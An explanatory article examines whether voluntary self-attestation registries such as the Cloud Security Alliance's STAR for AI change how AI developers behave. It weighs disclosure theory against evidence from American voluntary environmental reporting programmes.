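# Do public self-attestation registries improve AI developers' practices?

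## What is a public self-attestation registry?

A public self-attestation registry is an open list of companies' own statements that they follow certain practices or meet certain standards on safety, security or other risks, with no outside check on whether the statements are true. One body keeps the list and sets common entry rules, so that readers can find the statements and compare them. A company that makes such a promise only on its own website has made a self-attestation outside any registry. Other registries record the results of outside checks, such as a city's list of restaurants that passed a hygiene inspection.

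Cloud computing providers have used such registries for more than a decade, partly to save work. Before storing data with an outside supplier, a business often sends the supplier a long list of security questions. A supplier with thousands of customers would rather answer once, in public. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry association that runs one such registry, lists answering once as a benefit of joining. Companies that build or sell AI systems have begun to publish entries too. It is an open question whether being listed changes how they test, secure or restrict their systems, or mostly leads them to write documents.

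### Who does the checking

A self-attestation rests only on a first-party check, in which a company examines itself. In a second-party check, a customer examines its supplier. For example, the ACLU (2025), the American civil-liberties group, has a questionnaire for sellers of generative AI, with boxes for yes, no and not applicable, space for comments, and a column for the group's notes. The group also asks for copies of documents such as a model card, the short technical description that developers often publish with a model. Such a customer can press for more information and refuse to buy, but it still depends mostly on what the supplier writes.

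In a third-party audit, an independent body checks a company's claims against evidence and stated criteria. Certification, which may follow, is an outside body's formal statement that the company meets a named standard. The most relevant standard here is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It covers an organisation's management system for AI: who is responsible, how the organisation assesses risks, what it records and how it responds to problems. As the think tank CEPA explains, ISO does not inspect companies or award certificates. Private certification bodies do both, and another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for them.

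### Disclosure, practice and harm

Suppose a developer states in a registry that only a dozen named employees can copy its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The developer has disclosed something new, but its practice may not have changed. It may have cut the access list to make the statement true, cut it years earlier, or not cut it at all. Even if the developer did shorten the list because of the registry, harm may not fall, because a shorter list prevents thefts only if thieves would otherwise have got in through an employee who lost access.

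A registry shows what companies disclose and little else. Anyone can count the entries and measure how complete they are. Studying companies' practices requires access inside the company or evidence visible from outside, and studying harm requires incident records that cover enough time to show a difference. Companies that disclose more after joining a registry have therefore not necessarily changed their behaviour, and behaviour that is safer by written criteria has not necessarily reduced harm.

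### An entry in STAR for AI, step by step

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) opened STAR for AI on 23 October 2025 as an extension of STAR (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk), its older programme for cloud services. Level 1 is a self-assessment, and Level 2 adds a third party.

An entrant starts from the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security and governance measures called controls. Version 1.1 has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, four more objectives than the previous version, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026). One domain, with 13 controls, covers protecting the models themselves. Other controls are procedural. The first control in the audit domain is to have audit policies and review them at least annually or upon significant changes (Cloud Security Alliance, *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, 2026). The second is to conduct independent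 assessments at least once a year, and a Level 1 entrant can attest to this without an audit.

The company then fills in the AI-CAIQ (AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire), which turns the controls into yes-or-no questions. The current version has 320 questions, according to *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*, an auditor's guide to the two schemes (Colby, 2026). The company also records who owns each control, because an AI product usually has several layers: a cloud host, a model provider, a firm that connects models to other software, an application provider and the customer. A developer can fairly answer that someone else owns some controls. The form has a section for justifying each answer and giving evidence for it.

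One sample question, from the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), is "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" A developer's reply might look like this (the wording is invented for illustration):

> Yes. The security team reviews the audit policy every January and after any major change to the product. The head of security approved the current version on 14 January 2026. Control owner: application provider.

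That is a decent answer because it names a date and a responsible person, so somebody could later show it to be false. But it would be true even if the January review was cursory. An auditor would want to see the earlier versions and the record of approval, and to interview the reviewers. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for application providers list policies, logs, training records and system configurations among the evidence a company should keep, but a reader of the registry entry sees only the company's description of that evidence.

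The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) describes rules that also let a company answer yes to a control it has implemented with minor gaps, provided it documents the gaps and a plan with target dates for closing them. This is a sensible way to encourage candour, since a company that had to choose between claiming full implementation and answering no would be tempted to claim full implementation. But a tally of yes answers will overstate how many controls are fully in place, so anyone comparing two companies has to read the justifications.

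The company then uploads its self-assessment through the Alliance's online platform, and the Alliance publishes the listing once the company has met the entry requirements. A listing shows which questionnaire the company completed, which version it used and when. Valkit.ai, for example, sells validation software to life-science firms. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Valkit.ai* (2026) shows an AI questionnaire dated 16 March 2026 and a separate one for cloud security. The two questionnaires are easy to confuse. OpenAI develops AI, but the Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for OpenAI* (2024) include only the general cloud questionnaire.

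Entries expire unless the company renews them, but expired entries stay in the registry. In the cloud programme, for example, AI-Pro posted a self-assessment in July 2025 and did not update it within its validity period. The Cloud Security Alliance labelled it "Deprecated" and left it online, with a note that the label does not necessarily indicate non-compliance (*STAR Registry Listing for AI-Pro*, 2025). The label distinguishes a stale claim from a current one, but it does not show whether the company abandoned its controls or just forgot to file the update.

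### What the automated check reads

The Alliance sells an automated check called Valid-AI-ted, which sits between a bare self-assessment and an audit. A large language model grades the completed questionnaire, and a company that passes gets a badge on its listing. The tool launched for cloud entries in June 2025, and in November the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) extended it to AI entries, with benchmarks for "completeness, clarity, and governance maturity".

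The check appears to cover only the text of the answers. When the Cloud Security Alliance announced the tool, it described scores for each question and domain of the self-assessment but did not mention inspecting logs or testing systems. In *Valid-AI-ted*, Jim Reavis (2025), the Alliance's chief executive, presented the grading of questionnaires as a step towards a future registry that draws continuously on configuration data and audit logs. Companies upload supporting materials with some submissions, and a justification may describe evidence at length, but that description is still in the company's own words.

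The grader can therefore pass a false answer that is fluent and fail a true one that is terse. The Alliance says the badge shows that the company performed its self-assessment with care and "achieved a robust security baseline". Grading the answers can support the claim about care, but it cannot establish the baseline, which depends on the company's systems.

According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Submit to the STAR Registry*, the check costs $595, or nothing for corporate members, and includes up to ten scoring attempts within a year. The detailed scores go privately to the company, so the public sees the badge but not the number of attempts. Software vendors can also license the scoring rubric and the prompts. A company that scores badly on a control might realise that the control is missing and put it in place, which would be a real change in practice. It might equally reword its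 written answer and receive the same badge.

### What Level 2 requires now

Level 2 changed substantially in its first year, and some accounts still describe it as it was before. Reavis (2025), in *Announcing the AI Controls Matrix and ISO/IEC 42001 Mapping*, called the first version "provisional". From 20 November 2025, a company could obtain this version with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed AI-CAIQ and a passing Valid-AI-ted score. An outside auditor had therefore examined the company's management system, but no outside person had to check its answers on the controls matrix, which the Valid-AI-ted software scored. Microsoft and Zendesk, the first two companies to reach Level 2, qualified under these requirements.

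In March 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance introduced audits against the matrix itself. Its *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (2026) provide for certification bodies to assess companies against the matrix as part of an audit against ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 27001 (the older standard for managing information security), or both. Auditors score how well a company manages its controls on a maturity model, which the Alliance's *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (2026) introduced at the same time. The Alliance's *Guidelines for CPAs Providing CSA STAR or STAR for AI Attestation Program* (2026) also allow accountants to do the assessment, and they can build on a SOC 2 report, which is their opinion on a service company's security controls.

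The Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* now lists four routes to Level 2: ISO/IEC 27001 alone, ISO/IEC 42001 alone, the two together, or SOC 2. Each also requires an AI-CAIQ that has passed Valid-AI-ted. In August 2026, Colby was still telling companies that they could not reach Level 2 without ISO/IEC 42001, which was the old rule. A Level 2 listing from December 2025 may therefore reflect a different amount of outside scrutiny than one from December 2026. The Alliance's current programme page, *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, also uses the phrase "Level 1 certification" for a self-assessment with a Valid-AI-ted badge, although no outside body has audited anything.

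### Other schemes

Several neighbouring schemes mix the same ingredients:

- The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* is a form on which AI developers and other organisations report voluntarily on their own practices.
- GovRAMP (2026), which serves American public bodies that buy cloud products, has a self-reporting form on which suppliers describe their AI functions, data use and oversight.
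- AIUC-1 is a third-party certification for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and Lagonsin (2026), in *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*, reported that holders can now show it on their STAR listings.
- The Alliance's Trustworthy AI Pledge is a public commitment that a company can sign before it is ready for certification, as the Cloud Security Alliance's *Zero-to-Hero* (2026) explains.

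The Alliance also plans a Catastrophic Risk Annex to its controls matrix, which would extend STAR for AI to scenarios such as the loss of human oversight and uncontrolled system behaviour, according to Security MEA's *CSAI Foundation Advances Efforts to Secure the Agentic Control Plane*. These scenarios are closer to what worries people about the most capable models than a question on audit policies is. Pilot assessments are planned for the first half of 2027 and the first public registry entries for the second half, according to THE Journal's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Agentic AI Governance Work* (2026).

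### Compulsory government registries

Joining any of these schemes is voluntary unless a customer requires it. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes registries with a different purpose. Developers would have to register their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, in national databases so that governments could see which models exist and who is responsible for them. According to the paper, governments at the time had to rely on whatever developers volunteered.

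| | STAR for AI, Level 1 | Model registry in McKernon and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What an entry describes | An AI service and its controls | A frontier model and its developer |
| Who must enter | Nobody | Every developer of a qualifying model, before public deployment |
| Who runs it | An industry association | A national government |
| Who reads it | Anyone | Mainly officials, with confidentiality for sensitive details |
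| Updates | Renewal within a validity period | Confirmation or correction twice a year |
| Cost of staying out | Possible loss of custom | A fine set as a share of annual turnover, and business users barred from using the model |

The contents also differ. A developer would report the model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, a high-level description of its architecture, the security of its key components, the results of any tests for dangerous or other capabilities, and how it monitors the model after release. These are mostly facts about a particular model, whereas the AI-CAIQ deals mostly with an organisation's procedures.

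McKernon and colleagues proposed requiring developers only to report information they mostly already have, with no licences or mandatory safety standards. A developer could comply by registering a model with poor security and accurately saying so. The entries would also still be the developer's own account. Compulsory registration means that companies with something to hide can't simply stay off the list, as they could if it were voluntary, and fines give developers a reason to be accurate, but neither measure involves checking the entries. Some of the older registries that the proposal takes as models do include checks. In the American programme for dangerous pathogens and toxins, officials inspect the laboratories to confirm what they disclosed and run background checks on key staff.

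## How could publishing a claim change what a company does?

Nobody inspects a company that posts a voluntary self-assessment, so any effect on its practices has to come from something other than inspection. Buyers, investors or rivals may react to the entry, and managers may learn something from filling in the form. The company may also fear a lawsuit over a false answer, or a stricter law that would replace the registry. All of these can change what the company does, but most can also lead it to improve only its paperwork.

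### Buyers and investors

In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) studied American laws that make organisations publish information, such as nutrition labels and reports of toxic pollution. They describe an "action cycle" in which a law produces new information, users take it in and act differently, and the organisation notices the change and responds. The cycle can break at any of these points. A purchasing officer may never open an AI vendor's registry entry. Or she may read it and buy elsewhere without saying why, and the vendor may conclude that its price was too high.

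Fung and colleagues found that users act on information when it helps them get something they want, reaches them when and where they normally decide, and makes sense to them. Restaurants in Los Angeles have to show an inspector's hygiene grade in the window. Those with high grades gained revenue, and hygiene across the county improved. Hospital report cards had much less effect, because most patients still rely on their doctor, family and friends. Business buyers of AI services would probably respond less than diners but more than patients. They already send security questionnaires to suppliers, so a registry entry fits their routine. But few of them can judge 320 answers, and a buyer that needs one particular model has no alternative.

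The organisation also has to build users' reactions into its decisions. Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006), in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, call this "double-sided embeddedness" and consider it the most important condition for success. Even then, a change in behaviour may not serve the policy's purpose. For example, a nutrition label meant to reduce heart disease could lead shoppers to biscuits with fewer calories but more saturated fat.

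Managers sometimes act before the public sees any disclosure, based on a guess about how people will react. American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution almost a year before the first figures came out, and food companies introduced healthier products well before they had to label them. A registry could have the same effect, and a study that began measuring when the registry opened would miss any improvement made before then.

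Investors can encourage companies to publicise good practices or to play them down. In *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, Kim and Lyon (2014) cite several studies in which share prices fell after companies disclosed environmental measures or won green awards, apparently because shareholders saw the measures as a cost. Some companies therefore understate what they do, which Kim and Lyon call brownwash. An AI developer short of money might likewise play down an expensive safety programme, and a reader who took its registry entry at face value would underrate the developer's safety work.

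### Managers, lawyers and rivals

Writing a registry entry may change what a company does even if nobody reads it. For *The Hidden Work of Securities Disclosures* (2026), the legal scholars Timothy Lytton and Anne Tucker interviewed 20 people who had helped produce or oversee the disclosures of American mutual funds. The interviewees admitted that few retail investors read these documents, but drafting them gave the funds' lawyers authority inside the firm. When a portfolio manager drifted from the published strategy, a lawyer could point to the prospectus and demand a correction. The annual update also made staff from different departments compare the text with what the fund was doing.

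A questionnaire about AI could have similar effects. On the STAR for AI form, a company states who owns each control, and if it can't name an owner, it has found a gap. A security chief who wants a larger budget can also use rivals' answers to show the board that competitors have a control the company lacks. Outside lawyers already make similar comparisons for mutual funds, telling each one whether it is safely "in the antelope herd" or exposed to the lions. Such comparisons help laggards most, while a company ahead of its peers may learn that it could do less.

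The mutual-fund evidence may not apply well to AI registries. The interviewees were describing their own profession, and the study had no comparison group of funds without disclosure duties. More importantly, the law requires the funds to disclose, and Lytton and Tucker expect the benefits to last only while the regulator's enforcement remains credible and shareholders can sue. Companies in a voluntary registry face less legal pressure. Liability for false statements may add some, but it can also encourage vague claims, such as "we take a risk-based approach to model security", which are hard to prove false.

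### The threat of regulation

*Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) reviews research on voluntary environmental programmes, in which governments offer companies recognition or other modest rewards for doing more than the law requires. Companies joined to please customers and community groups, to avoid or soften regulation, and because their managers valued environmental leadership. In one economic model the paper discusses, a company does more voluntarily as the threat of regulation grows. The most effective programmes operated when companies faced community pressure and legislation was likely.

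A company that improves its practices to head off a law also has a reason to exaggerate the improvement. Voluntary commitments can persuade regulators to defer compulsory rules and can discourage consumer groups from organising to demand them. The public might still benefit if a voluntary measure achieves nearly as much as a law, sooner and at lower cost. But if the registry entries don't reflect real changes in practice, legislators have given up the law for nothing. Critics also worry that voluntary programmes take pressure off politicians by creating an impression of progress, even when no company intended this.

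### The unravelling result

Economists have a well-known argument that companies will disclose everything even if no law requires it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a seller of boxes of apples. The seller may label a box as holding at least some number of apples, or leave it unlabeled, but may not lie. If the label is "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that an unlabeled box is empty.

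With several sellers, disclosure starts with the best and works down, which is why economists call it unravelling. Suppose three AI services are worth 90, 60 and 30 to a buyer who can't tell them apart. If all three vendors stay silent, the buyer offers each the average, 60. The best vendor therefore proves its quality and gets 90. The average of the remaining two is now 45, so the middle vendor also proves its quality and gets 60. The buyer then knows that the remaining service is worth 30. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman facing a buyer who can detect that he is withholding something. The buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

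If this held for registries, staying off the list would be as damaging as a bad entry. But the most important condition, that sellers can't lie, doesn't hold for self-attestation. In Grossman's model, buyers can easily verify a claim after the sale, and in Milgrom's, product demonstrations or truth-in-advertising laws prevent lying. In a self-attestation registry, the vendor worth 30 can describe itself as worth 90. Grossman also considers the case in which nobody can verify claims. Good sellers then can't distinguish themselves and everybody gets the same price, which is the "lemons" problem. A warranty might solve it, because a seller who promises to pay if the product fails is staking money on its quality. For an AI service, this might be a contract to compensate customers after a data breach. Such a contract would need a failure that both sides can recognise, and would do little about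 harm to people who never signed it.

The result needs several other conditions too, as Dranove and Jin (2010) explain in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*:

- Disclosure must cost nothing. If it is expensive, only sellers above some level of quality bother, and silence is no longer proof of the worst.
- Sellers must know their own quality. A developer that has never tested its model for some danger has nothing to reveal, and one that tested and got a bad result can pass for one that never looked.
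- Quality must lie on a single scale. A service may protect customers' data very well and still be easy to misuse.
- Buyers must draw the right conclusion from silence.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the last condition in a laboratory game. Players with private information disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Companies that buy AI services may get very little such feedback, since a weak control can go unnoticed for years.

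Unravelling also concerns only disclosure, because in both models the seller's quality is already fixed and the seller chooses only how much to reveal. Disclosure improves practice if revealing higher quality raises the price by enough to cover the cost of improvement.

### Selective disclosure

When buyers have limited attention, sellers disclose selectively instead of fully, even if they don't lie. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the salesman has a number of facts about the product but the buyer can absorb only some of them, so the salesman reports the most favourable. The buyer assumes that the unreported facts are no better than the worst of those he heard, but he never learns how bad they are. A standard questionnaire helps because the registry's operator, rather than the company, chooses the topics. The company still chooses which products to enter and what to emphasise in its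 explanations.

Questionnaires can also distort how companies spend their effort. Dranove and Jin describe theoretical work in which a seller forced to disclose one aspect of quality invests in that aspect and cuts back on others. They also note that a drug company might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to publish all the findings. An AI developer required to publish every test for dangerous capabilities would be similarly tempted to test less.

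### Decoupling

In sociology, decoupling means adopting a policy on paper while daily work goes on as before. Meyer and Rowan (1977) observe in *Institutionalized Organizations* that many organisations survive by looking proper as much as by working efficiently. Laws, professions and public opinion define what a respectable organisation has, such as a safety department or a personnel policy, and organisations adopt these things to gain legitimacy. What they adopt often suits the actual work badly, and they avoid close inspection because it would expose the mismatch. They leave the work to professionals, keep goals vague and treat evaluation as a formality.

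A company that has a policy and a committee that meets can truthfully report both on a questionnaire, even if they have little effect on its work. Its staff need not be cynical either. Meyer and Rowan argue that a "logic of confidence and good faith" holds such organisations together. Everybody assumes that colleagues are doing their jobs properly, and many work hard behind the scenes to make that true.

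Their theory predicts more decoupling where outsiders find results hard to judge. Customers and governments can inspect a car, which limits how far its maker can depart from its formal plans, but a school's results are harder to appraise. AI safety seems closer to schooling, since a year without a disaster is weak evidence that a developer's precautions were adequate. Decoupling can be temporary, though. Kim and Lyon cite research on organisations that brought their actions into line with their rhetoric over time. Employees may later hold managers to a policy that was empty when the company adopted it.

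### Weak firms seeking a badge

A badge may be most valuable to a company that has shortcomings to offset. Kim and Lyon argue that growing companies are especially prone to exaggerate their environmental record, because they need permits to expand and regulators favour participants in voluntary programmes. Exaggeration is riskier where activists or regulators watch closely. Without such scrutiny, companies can exaggerate a great deal, as in the US energy department's greenhouse gas registry, whose members in aggregate reported reductions while their emissions rose.

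Strict entry rules keep weak companies out, but Coglianese and Nash describe a "participation paradox" in which governments that offer valuable benefits tend to set demanding requirements, so few companies apply. Even an official leadership programme can admit poor performers. The inspector general of the US Environmental Protection Agency reviewed the agency's flagship programme and found that some members had more violations and toxic releases than the average for their sector.

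### A small model of the decision to list

A simple, illustrative model combines these incentives. A company that does not yet follow a practice is deciding whether to join a registry that covers it. Being listed is worth B in extra sales or goodwill, and following the practice costs c. If the company lists without following the practice, somebody exposes the false entry with probability p, and exposure costs the company F in fines, lawsuits and lost business. The expected penalty is therefore pF.

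The company gets B − c if it adopts the practice and lists, B − pF if it lists falsely, and nothing if it neither adopts the practice nor lists. Adopting the practice is therefore best only when c is smaller than both B and pF. The table assumes the practice costs 2 (for example, $2 million).

| Expected penalty (pF) | Value of listing (B) | Adopt and list | List falsely | Stay out | Best choice |
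|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.4 | 0 | List falsely |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 2.9 | 0 | List falsely |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −2 | 0 | Stay out |
| 2.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Adopt and list |

An expected penalty of 0.1 might be a 2% chance of losing 5. With a penalty that small, a company gains by listing falsely, and a more valuable badge increases the gain. Raising the chance of exposure to 50% brings the expected penalty to 2.5 and deters false listing, but the company then stays off the registry unless listing is worth more than the practice costs. A registry operator who wants companies to adopt new practices needs both a valuable listing and a serious risk of exposure.

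A weakly policed registry can still lead companies to adopt cheap practices. If an annual policy review costs 0.05, which is less than even the 0.1 penalty, the company has reason to do it. Such a registry would therefore probably produce many policy reviews and few expensive security upgrades.

A company that already follows the practice for its own reasons incurs c whether or not it joins, so it joins for any positive B without changing its practices. In the third row of the table, only companies of this kind would join, so every entry would be true but the registry would have no effect on practice.

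The model ignores that not all companies are calculating or willing to lie, and that many false answers are honest mistakes. The value of listing also depends on the other numbers, because buyers who expect false entries will give less weight to every entry. Better checking could therefore raise B as well as p.

### Separating change from selection

Companies that already have good practices can join a registry most easily, so its members may look better than non-members from the first day. This selection effect can make a scheme look effective when it isn't. For example, members of an environmental scheme might release 60 tonnes of a pollutant on average while non-members release 100. If members were already at 60 before the scheme opened, it didn't cause the difference.

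Looking only at members over time brings a different error. Suppose that members cut their releases from 100 tonnes to 90 after joining. The organisers could announce a 10% reduction. But if similar non-members went from 100 to 88 over the same years, perhaps because cleaner equipment had become cheaper, then members did slightly worse than everyone else. The method called difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

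(90 − 100) − (88 − 100) = −10 + 12 = +2

Members released 2 tonnes more than if they had followed the non-members' trend. There is no sign in the data that the scheme cut pollution.

The method removes any fixed difference between the groups, but it assumes that both would have followed the same trend without the scheme. If companies join just when they are about to replace an old plant, the estimate wrongly includes the new plant's effect. If growing companies have more to gain from a green image, as Kim and Lyon's theory suggests, the estimate may instead understate the scheme's effect, since their pollution would tend to rise anyway. The comparison also misses part of the effect if non-members copy the members.

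Researchers also need figures from before the scheme began and the same figures for companies that stayed out. Coglianese and Nash found that governments rarely establish such a baseline and that comparable data on non-participants are rarely available. The problem is worse for frontier AI developers because there are so few of them. If most joined a registry, there would be almost none left to compare them with.

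## Did voluntary environmental reporting cut pollution?

Researchers have evaluated several American programmes in which companies reported their own pollution or promised to reduce it. Most studies found small effects or none, and one found that joining made members pollute more. The closest precedent for an AI registry is the US Department of Energy's voluntary greenhouse gas registry, usually called 1605(b) after the section of the 1992 Energy Policy Act that created it. Many participants were electric utilities, which also had to report their fuel use to a federal regulator. Two researchers could therefore calculate the utilities' emissions and compare them with what the utilities had claimed.

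### What the greenhouse gas registry accepted

The Act let companies report reductions achieved by any method, including closing a plant or obeying a law, as the Department of Energy's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006) explain. The department had to decide how companies should measure those reductions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted them to report emissions for the whole company and compare them with those of a past year. The Department of Energy feared that strict rules would deter companies, so it let them choose, according to GAO's *Department of Energy* (1998), a review by Congress's auditors.

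A utility could report on the whole company or on individual projects, such as an upgrade to one power station. It could also choose the baseline from which it measured its reductions. University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007) lists the options: any year from 1987 to 1990, an average of those years, or a hypothetical baseline, the company's own estimate of what it would otherwise have emitted. For 1997, only 56 of the 156 participants filed a report on the whole company, according to the *Testimony of Jay Hakes*, whose agency ran the registry.

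Staff checked the reports for arithmetic and consistency but did not verify that any reduction had happened. Two companies could also claim the same reduction. For example, if a business installed efficient lights, both the business and the utility that now supplied it with less electricity could report the saving. Participants were under some legal pressure to be truthful, because they had to certify their figures and lying to a federal agency is a crime. Even so, Hakes told Congress in 1999 that the programme was "primarily designed as a registry for claims of reductions". The quotation appears in Lewis (2025), *CEI Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations*, a submission from a free-market group that had long campaigned against giving companies tradable credits for such claims.

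The reductions reported to the registry grew from 73 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for 1994 to 184 million for 1995. GAO attributed the growth to more companies reporting and to earlier participants reporting more, so the rise does not by itself show that companies had increased their efforts.

### How a true entry can mislead

Suppose a utility emitted 11.0 million tonnes in 1989, when a drought cut its hydroelectric output and it burned more coal, and 10.0 million in 1990, a normal year. By 1997 it had upgraded one power station, which then emitted 0.4 million tonnes less for the same output, but generating more electricity to meet higher demand added 1.2 million tonnes. Its 1997 total was 10.0 − 0.4 + 1.2 = 10.8 million tonnes.

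| What the utility reports | Baseline (million tonnes) | 1997 (million tonnes) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The upgraded power station, against its own past | 3.0 | 2.6 | Cut of 0.4 |
| The whole company, against 1990 | 10.0 | 10.8 | Rise of 0.8 |
| The whole company, against 1989 | 11.0 | 10.8 | Cut of 0.2 |
| The whole company, against its estimate without the upgrade | 11.2 | 10.8 | Cut of 0.4 |

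The registry's rules allowed all four entries, and three of them show a cut. None contains a false number, although the last depends on an estimate of something nobody can observe. Thomas Lyon, one of the two researchers who compared entries with fuel records, made a similar point about the real utilities: "The problem is not that companies are lying".

The upgrade in this example was still a real improvement, and a fair test of the registry should count it. One way to do this is to measure carbon intensity, which for a utility is emissions per unit of electricity. If the company generated 10.0 million megawatt-hours in 1990 and 11.2 million in 1997, its carbon intensity fell from 1.00 to 0.96 tonnes per megawatt-hour. If a registry prompted many such upgrades, members' carbon intensity should fall faster than non-members', even if growing demand raises members' total emissions.

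AI registries leave similar room for choice, since a developer decides which of its products to enter.

### What the fuel records showed

*Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) compared the utilities' entries with their actual emissions. Taken together, members reported reductions while their emissions rose and non-members' emissions fell. According to the University of Michigan's account of an earlier version of the study, 323 of 550 reports over eight years (59%) came from utilities whose emissions had gone up. The university's press release described this as "about 60 percent of companies", although the figure is a share of reports.

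Members' emissions would probably have risen even without the registry, because members tended to be large utilities with growing demand. Carbon intensity is therefore a better measure of whether their practices improved, and Kim and Lyon found that joining had no significant effect on it, though they may not have detected a small benefit. But a reader of the registry would have thought members' total emissions were falling when they were rising, and would have had no good reason to prefer members to non-members.

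It is less clear why utilities joined. The 2007 version of the paper found that members were more likely to be in states where many people belonged to environmental groups. The 2011 version found instead that pressure from such groups made utilities less likely to join. Kim and Lyon took this as a sign that the groups saw the registry as greenwash.

Manufacturers also used the registry, and the evidence on them is somewhat more favourable. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih, in *Corporate Environmental Behavior*, used confidential census data to match each participating plant with a similar plant outside the programme. Participants' spending on electricity fell by about 4–8% relative to the matched plants, and the difference lasted at least three years. The researchers found no reduction in direct emissions from burning fuel.

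This is the best evidence that a self-reporting registry changed what companies did, but it is hard to know how much of the change the registry caused. Most participants belonged to at least one other government programme, and the reporting form did not record which. Matching also accounts only for differences that appear in the data. Two plants of the same size in the same industry may look identical in a census even if only one has a manager who cares about energy.

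The Department of Energy tightened the rules in 2006. A company emitting more than 10,000 tonnes a year now had to count emissions from its whole operation before it could "register" a reduction, though it could still report on selected parts without registering, according to *Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2006) in the eCFR, the online text of the federal rules. By then, the main reward for registering had disappeared. According to Lewis, the department had designed the stricter system to award credits that companies could use under a future emissions cap, but concluded in 2005 that it had no legal power to award them.

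Kim and Lyon's comparison predates these stricter rules, so it does not show whether they worked. The Department of Energy's *Rescinding Reporting Requirements, Certification, Independent Verification, and DOE Review* (2025) later proposed to drop the certification of reports, the encouragement to have them independently verified, and the department's own review.

Researchers could study 1605(b) only because the government already collected fuel and energy data from companies inside and outside the registry. Few of the practices in the AI-CAIQ produce mandatory records like these, so a registry of AI developers could be just as misleading for years without anyone being able to count the misleading entries.

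### Climate Wise

Climate Wise, which the EPA ran from 1993 until about 2000, required more of its members than 1605(b) did. Companies had to estimate their baseline emissions, choose future actions to reduce them and report their progress. The EPA supplied a checklist of measures, such as modifying boilers and recovering waste heat, along with guides to energy efficiency and free telephone advice from experts.

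Morgenstern and colleagues evaluated Climate Wise with the same census data. Members' electricity spending rose slightly relative to similar plants, but the difference disappeared after two years. One possible explanation, given in the magazine Resources, is that some companies switched from fuel to electricity to reduce their direct emissions. The researchers gave the increase little weight and concluded that the programme had at most a negligible effect. The agencies that ran the two programmes had credited them with fairly large reductions, but neither programme changed fuel and electricity spending by more than 10%, and the effect was probably below 5%.

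Electric utilities that joined Climate Challenge, another programme of the period, reduced their emissions by about as much as utilities that did not, according to research that Coglianese and Nash summarise. This fits Kim and Lyon's result, since many of the utilities in the greenhouse gas registry also belonged to Climate Challenge.

### The 33/50 programme

The strongest evidence for a voluntary programme comes from 33/50, which the EPA launched in the early 1990s. The EPA asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Joining was easy, and the main reward was public recognition. Manufacturers already had to report these chemicals to a compulsory public inventory, so anyone could follow members' releases. Total releases fell by more than the target, and the EPA ended the programme in 1996.

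The target's baseline year came before the programme, so the measured reduction could include cuts made before the programme began. Suppose releases were 100 tonnes in 1988, 80 when the programme began and 50 in 1995. The EPA could announce that releases had halved, but the programme could have caused at most 30 tonnes of the 50-tonne fall, and less if releases were already falling when it began.

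Several teams tried to isolate the programme's own effect, and Coglianese and Nash review their results:

- Khanna and Damon found that joining reduced toxic releases by about 28% over the first three years.
- Innes and Sam also found a reduction, mostly in 1991 and 1992.
- Vidovic and Khanna found that companies had made most of the reductions credited to the programme before it began. They suggested that members joined to claim credit for work they had already done.
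- Gamper-Rabindran looked at industries separately. In chemicals, the benefit disappeared once she removed two substances that damage the ozone layer, which companies had to phase out anyway under the Montreal Protocol.

Resources goes further on the study that excluded the two substances, reporting that membership was associated with higher emissions of the rest.

33/50 may still have led some companies to cut certain chemicals sooner, and its effect may have differed by industry. But the 28% estimate, which is sometimes cited alone, should be cited with the later work that attributed much of it to timing and to binding rules on two chemicals.

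The EPA had also announced plans for compulsory limits on most of the 17 chemicals before the programme started. Companies that expected these limits had reason to start cutting early, at their own pace, even without a voluntary programme. Companies made larger cuts in states with strong environmental groups, where they may have expected stricter rules. Members also faced fewer inspections and enforcement actions, although the programme had not promised this, which made membership more valuable but reduced regulators' scrutiny of volunteers.

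### Responsible Care before outside certification

The American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989 in response to the Bhopal disaster of 1984, when gas leaking from a pesticide plant in India killed thousands of people. The association required its members to take part. One of the programme's codes committed them to keep reducing what their plants released to air, water and land. Each year a company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the assessment and sent it to the association. Until 2002 nobody outside the company had to check it, and companies faced no penalty for failing to carry out the codes.

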